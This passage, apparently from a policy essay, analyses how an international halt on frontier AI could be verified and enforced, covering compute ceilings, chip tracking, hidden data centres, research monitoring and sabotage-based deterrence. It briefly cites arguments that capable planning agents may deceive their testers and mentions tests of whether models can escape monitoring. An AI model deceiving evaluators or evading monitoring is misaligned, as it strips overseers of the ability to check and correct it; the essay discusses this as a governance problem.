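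Kaplan's disclosure also shortens the useful life of a strict ceiling such as the MIRI draft's $10^{24}$ FLOP. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today would fit under that ceiling in 6.3 years, but one that takes $10^{26}$ would fit in 4.2. At the sixfold rate, the waits would be 3.9 and 2.6 years. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, and they matter more the closer current models are to the ceiling.

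In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Plan A allows algorithms to be published on the assumption that inspectors will monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If $10^{26}$ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train one. Another commenter concludes only that Plan A's pause cannot last as long as hoped.

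Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who has tried to estimate the size of training runs, replies that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of the year's models, so the strongest ones could have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken $3 \times 10^{26}$. Newer methods might be three times as efficient, so someone using them would still need about $10^{26}$ to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Kaplan's figure does not establish how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which is what matters for an agreement.

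Anthropic also reached these results with its own methods, most of which are secret. A defector with the same number of chips but only public methods would probably get a weaker model. The disclosure is therefore more troubling for Plan A, which would require Anthropic to publish its methods, than for the MIRI draft, which would forbid sharing them.

Some developers would rather limit something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so limiting loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would combine tests of what finished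 models can do and whether they can escape monitoring with measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Outside evaluators would have access to the developers' internal processes.

These would be better measures for companies that cooperate. They are less useful against a covert defector, because an evaluator can't test a model without access to it. A large cluster, however, uses electricity and leaves purchase records even if its owner denies that it exists. An agreement aimed at defectors will probably have to keep relying on chip counts and lower its thresholds as algorithms improve.

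### Why the number of capable actors matters

As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, more actors can build one. Suppose there are ten capable actors, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of defecting. The chance that at least one defects within ten years is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With three actors it is 26%. To keep the ten-year risk below 10% with ten actors, each one's yearly chance would have to be about 0.1%.

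If better algorithms increased the number of capable actors to a hundred, the chance would be 63% *every year*. This is the main reason a halt that works well for five years may fail in its fifteenth, even if no government's commitment weakens.

These figures again assume that the actors defect independently. At the other extreme, all ten might defect only in the same circumstances, such as a war or the collapse of the treaty. The chance of any defection within ten years would then be only about 10%, but if it happened, ten defectors would be racing each other. Real actors are somewhere in between. A defection may also fail because the defector runs out of money or skill, or because others stop it.

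A large group is dangerous even if everyone in it means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each must judge, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If each actor goes ahead whenever it thinks the step is worthwhile, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is much too optimistic.

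For example, suppose that building superintelligence now would have a true value of −1 to the world. Each actor's estimate of that value has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the value is positive. With five actors, the chance that at least one does so is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. If the five instead voted and followed the majority, the chance of building would be only 3%.

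The actor who breaks a halt for the good of humanity is therefore likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger, and it may well take too few precautions for the same reason. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an actor that disagrees with the rest of its group gives weight to their judgement before acting alone. It can share its evidence with them, follow a vote, or ask itself why nobody else has gone ahead. A developer convinced that its system is safe might learn something from the restraint of nine equally capable rivals. But the principle will not restrain an actor that knows the risk to others and expects to profit anyway.

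## Whether a forbidden project would be detected

A forbidden project is easiest to detect if it needs a lot of hardware. Only a few factories make AI chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so inspectors can count the chips and find most of the buildings. A forbidden agent is much harder to find, because a model becomes an agent mostly through the software around it.

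### Why most proposals limit training instead of agency

To enforce a ban on agents, inspectors would have to check how people run models. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses three sources of this information: identifiers that show when an agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents have done. A company that runs a model for its customers could supply all three, since every request passes through its computers, but nobody could supply them for an open-weight model on a private laptop. The logs would also contain a lot of customers' private information.

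*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes basing the rules on how autonomously an agent operates. Autonomy is more closely tied to the danger than the size of a training run is, but inspectors can determine it only by watching the agent in use.

Testing the model is not a good substitute. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable "long-term planning agent", because such an agent has an incentive to deceive its testers. They therefore want to stop developers from building these agents, by having regulators control the resources needed to build them and require developers to report on their work.

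Cohen and colleagues want to ban a type of agent, but regulators would mostly track what is needed to build one. That includes chips, and should also include any highly capable model, since a scaffold and a little further training can turn it into such an agent. A limit on training requires inspection only until the training run ends, but a ban on long-term planning agents also requires inspectors to know who holds the finished model and what they do with it.

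This is why most proposals limit training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying agreements. The four that set numerical limits all cap the operations used in training, at between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP.

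Inspectors may be able to enforce a halt on training without seeing any code or data. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security says early research makes it possible to tell from a cluster's energy use and activity whether it is training a model or running one. But this method would not distinguish an agent from a chatbot, because both are finished models that somebody is running.

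### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of how inspections could work. Under their scheme, companies and governments declare their large clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to check that the declarations are true and that nobody has left anything out.

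For example, a company might declare that it spent three months training a medical model on 20,000 chips. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips did this work and that the model obeys the rules, perhaps by testing whether it can help someone make a weapon. They would also have to rule out any large undeclared job in the company's known data centres, and any data centre they don't know about.

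Someone who wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these four checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but find only 30% of hidden data centres, a well-informed cheat will build a hidden data centre and face a 30% chance of being caught. Better monitoring of declared sites would barely raise that chance.

Baker and colleagues aim to detect only large projects, which they define as those using thousands of high-end chips for several months. They accept that this would miss small-scale use of a frontier model, and that such use might still be dangerous.

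### Six ways to check

They describe six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of methods that could in principle carry out all four checks by itself.

| Layer | What it would show | How ready it is | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each chip processed | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough | Possibly replacing millions of chips |
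| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | In development | Up to one device per chip, and some redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and re-running | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Some technical problems unsolved | Sensors, and separate clusters that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Usable soon | Cheap, but depends on how loyal the staff are to a cheat |
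| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Usable soon | Cheap, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's help | Already in use | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

*Security features inside chips* could give the most precise information. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could keep a signed record of every job. Confidential computing could let an inspector test a company's model without the inspector seeing the model or the company seeing the test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic.

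At present, though, these features mostly help an operator who wants to prove something. Egan explains that someone running today's chips can often prove that they ran a particular program. An agreement also needs proof that they ran nothing else. The features can also be insecure. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at 30,000 US dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars. At the same price, replacing all of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips would cost around 600 billion dollars.

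*Network taps* are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data moving between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the proprietary hardware that connects the chips for taps to capture all the data.

*Sensors* measure things like the electricity chips use. If a declared job should have taken two months and the chips ran at full power for three, the operator would have to explain the extra month. Inspectors would combine this with *re-running*, which means repeating random pieces of the declared training on their own computers to see whether they get roughly the same results. They don't need to repeat much. If 5% of the pieces are false and a re-run always exposes a false one, a sample of 60 random pieces will include at least one of them about 95%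 of the time. If 1% are false, the same sample will find one only 45% of the time. Researchers are still working on how to rule out convincing fakes.

The sensors' margin of error matters more as training requires less computing. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the computing at a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% would be equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could perform about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations in a year at full output. According to Kaplan, that is more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Baker and colleagues expect this kind of monitoring to work best in the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of unexplained computing is less dangerous.

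The other three layers depend on people, and they are the main way to look for forbidden research.

Combining several imperfect methods can work quite well. In the stag-hunt example, a country that was 40% sure its rival would cooperate needed inspectors who could find a secret project 62% of the time. Three independent methods that each found 28% of such projects would together find 63%. Real methods are not fully independent, because a government that controls both a site and its staff can interfere with several at once. But getting round the technical checks takes more people, any of whom might reveal the project.

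Inspections have to protect secrets too. A device that one country installs in another's data centre could be used for spying or sabotage, so both would need to approve the design and examine the finished devices. For sensitive tests, they could use a jointly secured cluster. The inspecting country would supply and run the equipment inside, while the inspected country would control what left the building. If only a short answer such as "compliant" could leave, nobody could steal a model's weights.

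### How long the technology would take

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that countries could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Plan A team expects the equipment to monitor declared data centres to take one to two years. Baker and colleagues give no date. They found a plausible approach to every problem they identified, but expect that a determined state could get round the hardware-based layers until engineers make substantial progress.

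Part of the disagreement may come from different assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve rapidly, and the rules apply even to secret military uses. Plan A first moves nearly all chips to a limited number of monitored sites, which makes the engineering easier but requires much more political agreement at the start.

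Engineers began testing parts of such a system in 2026. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed* (2026). A startup, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and will publish its failures as well as its successes. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so it has a reason to sound optimistic, and it reports no results from either project yet. Success on one rack would also fall far short of showing that two hostile governments would trust such a system with millions of chips.

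The verification field has been very small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Future of Life Institute workshop where about 40 people mostly agreed on a first version of the detector to build. They found almost nobody in China working on verification for treaties. Baker and colleagues list only US$4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading type of device, and a further US$2 to 10 million expected in 2025 for related hardware. Funding may become less of an obstacle, since in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

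Governments could begin a halt before this technology was ready. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator can switch them off, and it is fairly easy to check that they stay off. Better technology would mainly let people keep using their chips during an agreement. It matters most for Plan A, in which companies continue to train powerful models and inspectors have to tell permitted training from forbidden training. The MIRI draft depends less on the technology because it forbids most large training runs, but inspectors would still need a way to confirm that chips running existing models were doing only that.

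### Tracing the chips that already exist

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress says in the same Center for Humane Technology interview that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of those. Only three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. If that worked, a hidden project could use only chips its owners obtained before tracking began.

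Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is because most of the chips are in giant data centres that are very hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The number of chips in the missing 1.5% depends on whether the percentage applies to all existing chips or only to China's, and Astral Codex Ten uses it both ways. Plan A's scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and 1.5% of those is 3 million. If China still had an eighth of the total, 1.5% of its share would be 375,000. A hidden project with 3 million chips would have six times as many as the one in Plan A's scenario, while a project with 375,000 would have somewhat fewer.

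Public evidence falls well short of 98.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million, or 5%, unexplained. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15% of the chips. Governments could do much better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records and send inspectors, but the 98.5% figure is an untested forecast of what cooperating governments could achieve.

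Smuggling shows how inaccurate the records can be. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. Its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. In its campaign for tighter controls, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an older estimate that 140,000 chips, worth 5 to 7 billion US dollars, were smuggled in 2024 alone.

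An agreement might miss fewer chips than these figures suggest. The smugglers were evading a US agency with very few resources, in countries that had little reason to help it. Under an agreement, China could require its companies to declare smuggled chips, and many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that inspectors could visit.

The greater difficulty would be telling whether China had declared everything. Epoch AI's highest and lowest estimates of the number of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's estimates of China's total differ by 3 million. China could therefore omit several hundred thousand chips and still declare a total that looked reasonable to outsiders. A separate ChinaTalk analysis tried to narrow the range by estimating how many chips China's AI companies need. The result nearly matched a count based on shipments,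 but the writer admits that the estimate involved a lot of guessing.

Nvidia's records are also becoming less useful for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. To trace Huawei's chips, American inspectors would need access to records in China, where the government could alter them. The inspectors could check the sales figures against the factories' capacity, but only to within some margin.

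Starting to track chips before there is a treaty would help. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require American chips to report where they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours a method based on delay. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip is far away, since the network might just be busy.

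### Searching for hidden data centres

If chips are missing from the records, inspectors have to look for the buildings that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need some 10 megawatts of power and have distinctive cooling equipment. In the one study they rely on, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 100 kilowatts.

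These results are for data centres that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is concealing a site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors can rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than public research suggests. Plan A's hidden project would be larger still, with 500,000 H100-equivalents. However, Plan A estimates how many chips China could divert without giving the US "unambiguous evidence", and the US might well have strong suspicions.

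Even a modest hidden site could matter. The smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect could train a model on the scale of many 2026 releases within months. A thousand H100s running at full output could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling on training compute in 12 days. The draft limits an undeclared cluster to 16 H100-equivalents, which is hundreds of times smaller than anything satellites can find, so inspectors would have to rely on purchase records, chip tracking and informants to enforce that limit.

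A hidden project becomes harder to detect each year that governments wait, because chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that computing power per watt rises 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building could hold the equivalent of about 100,000 of today's H100s after five years. An agreement to track all new chips would largely prevent this, since a hidden project would have to keep using old ones.

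Someone might try to avoid data centres by linking up ordinary computers, but for now this seems unlikely to work in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and personal computers. Inspectors therefore do not need to monitor people's laptops to prevent large training runs.

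A wide search also produces false alarms. If inspectors checked a thousand large sites a year and wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would raise ten false alarms, probably far more than the number of real violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then conduct a focused investigation, and demand more intrusive checks only if doubts remain. This requires officials to judge unclear evidence under pressure, and Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that such judgements are the plan's weakest point. Officials may explain away a real warning because they want an agreement to survive, or exaggerate a weak one because they want to race.

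### Watching research

An agreement that restricts research, as the MIRI draft does, needs a different sort of evidence. A new algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics or a small file that anyone can copy, and a researcher can memorize it and take it to another country. Baker and colleagues chose to track chips instead because stored data and algorithms take up so little physical space that accounting for them is more intrusive. Only two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where AI researchers work, and Aaron Scher of MIRI is the lead author of both.

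Chip monitoring can reveal some forbidden research, because researchers often have to train models to find out whether an idea works. It would miss work that needs few chips, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on people to detect that work.

Baker and colleagues would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, so they could recognise a lie. Staff could report violations anonymously and might receive a reward. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. In interviews, inspectors would ask a narrow set of agreed questions and look for contradictions between the answers. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could easily abuse them.

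Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the permission of the government they are watching. Nuclear arms inspectors already depend on them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations this way. Countries with weak intelligence services might trust the US and China to watch each other. Scher and Thiergart rate information from human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and usable in under a year. New hardware would take far longer to set up, but nobody knows how much human sources would reveal.

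The chance that someone reveals a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 300 people knew of a secret project and each had an independent 0.2% chance per year of revealing it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did so within five years. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. Both figures are probably too high for a government project, because the government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

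AI is likely to reduce the number of engineers a forbidden project needs, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. The project would still need managers and people to maintain the data centre. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it, although someone could remove that training. AI systems need chips to run on, so as they replace human researchers, more of the evidence will be in data centres, where inspectors have better tools.

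Plan A would avoid policing research in this way by having developers publish it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this on the grounds that people could then learn which research was dangerous and stop doing it. Inspectors would no longer have to search for people sharing forbidden ideas, but they would have to check that developers were publishing everything. They could, for example, repeat a published method on a small scale and see whether it worked as well as expected from the performance of the developer's own models.

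A few theorists working in secret would probably escape notice under any of these arrangements. But they would normally need many chips to build a powerful system from their ideas, which would give inspectors another chance to find them.

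## What could be done about a defector

Detecting a forbidden project helps only if other governments can stop it within its *breakout time*, the time a defector needs from starting to break an agreement until it has the forbidden system. They have to find the project, decide what to do and carry out the decision, so they need

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{breakout}}.$$

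Suppose a government secretly trains a model with $10^{26}$ operations on 10,000 H100s. At half of the chips' full output, this takes nearly eight months. If intelligence agencies need four months to notice the site and two more to be sure of its purpose, other governments have less than two months to agree on a response and carry it out. With 100,000 H100s, the training takes 23 days and finishes before the agencies notice the site. The real breakout time is probably longer, because training runs often go wrong and the government still has to use the finished model to build weapons or make money.

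Breakout time also depends on what an agreement lets countries keep, so it would be shorter under Plan A than under the MIRI draft. Someone may need only an afternoon to break a ban on all agents by putting a scaffold around a downloaded model. The police could punish that person afterwards but could hardly intervene in time.

### From diplomacy to force

The easiest defector to stop is a company in a country that wants to keep the agreement, because the government there can send in the police and cut off the electricity. When the defector is a government, other governments have to act from outside the country, and their options depend heavily on how powerful the defector is.

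*Diplomacy* can start within days. A government can ask for an explanation in private, demand an inspection, or offer something in return for restraint. A small holdout that wants better hospitals may accept inspectors in exchange for access to AI. A great power that has decided to race has little reason to accept such an offer, and may keep talking to gain time.

*Sanctions* usually take months or years to hurt. They put heavy pressure on a small country that depends on trade, but a great power can absorb more of the damage and retaliate against countries that need its goods. They are therefore more useful for persuading a hold-out to join than for stopping a training run already under way.

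*Export controls* prevent a country from buying more chips, but do not affect the ones it already has. If governments impose them early, they may be enough against a hold-out that cannot make its own chips. China has a chip industry and has obtained hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, so export controls would only lengthen its breakout time.

Governments might also be able to disable chips already sold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that would stop working without a signed operating licence from a government. If a country claimed to have lost some chips, the authorities could refuse to license them. This would be much faster than sanctions, but it would work only on chips built with the mechanism, and a capable state might find a way round it.

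*Sabotage* ranges from corrupting a training run to destroying equipment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it would probably only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Operators who noticed a similar attack on their chips could turn off the power to stop it spreading.

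*Force* is the last resort. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries in an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A large data centre is an easy target in a small country with no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally. But in a nuclear-armed country, the same strike could start a war that kills more people than the project was likely to kill. North Korea has a small economy, but striking it would carry a risk similar to that of striking a great power.

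A coalition led by the US and China could therefore probably stop most small hold-outs if it found them in time. A defection by the US or China would be harder to stop.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep great powers from racing, an idea it calls *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta.

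Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would rather wreck a rival's superintelligence project than let it finish. A state with sole control of superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully, and they would also be in danger if its owner lost control of it. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has less reason to begin.

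The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why retaliation would not be enough. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi},$$

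where $\pi$ is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, $D$ is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and $I$ is the initial cost. If $I$ is 1, $D$ is 100 and the strike has a 10% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 910. With a 90% chance it need be worth only about 12. Countries that can protect their nuclear weapons are therefore very costly to attack. In the same model, the first country to build AGI that it can control dominates its rival completely, so the rival has no credible way to strike back.

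MAIM would work only if rivals could see and damage each other's projects and knew roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the main red line should be fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design their successors without human researchers. Governments would respond in steps, starting with covert interference, so that the other side had chances to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes physical strikes on data centres and their energy supply among the more severe steps. Countries would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike killed fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a race. Over time, inspections would replace much of the spying.

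Hendrycks and Khoja think the two physical conditions already hold. The largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

### Whether rivals could see enough

A training run is much harder to interpret than a missile launch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials even though China's AI programme was an obvious intelligence target. Chips and data centres are visible from outside, but a new algorithm may not be. Arnold also worries about false alarms. The US might see China collecting chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence.

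If missing a real project would be a disaster, a government may attack on weak evidence. Suppose that failing to stop a real project is ten times as bad as attacking a harmless one, and that attacking a real project always works and does no harm. If the project is real with probability $p$, the expected harm is $10p$ from waiting and $1-p$ from attacking, so the government should attack whenever $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. At that threshold, ten out of eleven attacks would hit harmless projects. A rival that knew this might strike first.

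Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them because states would agree on inspections and discuss what they considered unacceptable. MIRI answers that this is partly circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage but cannot make a precise threat until they can see what the other side is doing. They might have to threaten unrelated assets instead, which is closer to blackmail.

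The red line is also disputed. MIRI objects that governments would have very little time to respond once AIs had taken over research, and that developers could approach this point in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months or years, not days. They add that red lines can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

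The automation of research is gradual, though, whereas an attack that blacks out a country is a single event. If Amodei is right that AI's own contribution is already the main reason for faster progress, developers have moved far towards the red line without provoking any such response.

MIRI would move the red line back to the chip factories and concentrations of chips that frontier AI needs. Governments could detect these much more easily and would have more time to act, but they would give up more of AI's benefits. MAIM would then become a way to enforce a halt like the one in MIRI's draft.

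### Whether the threat would be credible

Even perfect information would not make sabotage an effective deterrent by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack. Suppose a state has spent 10 units on its programme and would gain 100 by finishing. If it stops, it loses 10. If it continues and sabotage has a 90% chance of success, it has a 90% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of gaining 100, for an average gain of 1. To deter the state, a successful attack would have to do more than 12 units of damage in addition to destroying the programme, which is more than the programme cost.

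Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to talk would reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then justify "sober next steps". These consequences would be in addition to the loss of the programme. But MIRI warns that deterrence by punishment is generally less stable and more likely to escalate than deterrence by making an attempt fail.

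The threat of retaliation might also deter the attackers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND says the basic threat "just isn’t credible" without the use of nuclear weapons, and proposes mutual restraint and resilience.

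A country can also make sabotage less effective by building data centres in protected places, spreading training over several sites, or preparing to rebuild. Wildeford and Delaney suggest the US might do this and promise massive retaliation instead of accepting MAIM. They admit this would be risky.

Some recent American proposals aim to protect US AI from attack or disruption. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, seeks ways to deter hostile actions against US AI assets. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to prevent disruption to American progress. Resilience could prevent a war by making a first strike less attractive, but it would also protect a country that wanted to race. It could also weaken MAIM, which depends on rivals leaving their projects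 open to attack.

In MIRI's tabletop exercises, players representing the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI says this is a limited sample. If real sabotage worked the same way, it could gain time for alignment research, but it could not by itself enforce a long halt.

### Letting each side destroy the other's chips

Plan A would build this vulnerability into the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which the US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the US. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the defector's data centres. Chip factories and AI-run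 industry would be similarly exposed, because otherwise a defector could quickly rebuild. Each country would keep a reserve matching the chips it had before the deal.

The scheme is meant to solve a problem that Plan A creates. The deal slows progress in software while the supply of chips keeps growing. Forethought, a research group, calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down after compute had grown by a factor $k$, the explosion would therefore go faster by a factor of

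$$5^{\log_{10} k}.$$

That is a factor of 25 in 2033 and 625 in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A defector could also start using all the published algorithms that regulators had banned.

Forethought thinks this matters less if an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone. It matters much more if the risk without the deal is 10% and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, because a failed deal would then create a danger that might never have existed.

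To prevent such an explosion, the other country would have to detect the violation and destroy the chips within hours or days. A defector could copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before the attack, and might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the site. The arrangement is also harder to enforce with more than two powers. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of China but not of the US, the US would have to rely on China to destroy them.

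Forethought is most worried that a leader would decide not to attack. Under MAD, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. The same fear would work against Plan A, because China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, the US would destroy China's. China would also be worse off in a later race. In the 2040 scenario it has more than half as many chips as the US, but if both countries lost everything except their reserves, it would have only a tenth as many as the US. To attack, China would have to accept these losses, and the destruction of much of its economy, because it believed the explosion was too dangerous for anyone.

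One way to make the threat more credible would be to have AI systems carry out the attack without human approval if they detect a violation. But a false alarm could then destroy both economies. Baker and colleagues recommend asking for an explanation first, and officials would have no chance to do so.

Forethought leans towards limiting chips and allowing software to improve slowly, much like the compromise one of the scenario's contributors suggested. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. Forethought acknowledges that software is more likely to leak to hidden projects, and that more capable AI may be easier to understand if it is made with large amounts of compute rather than cleverer algorithms. It is unsure which approach is safer, and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

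### Deciding what counts as a violation

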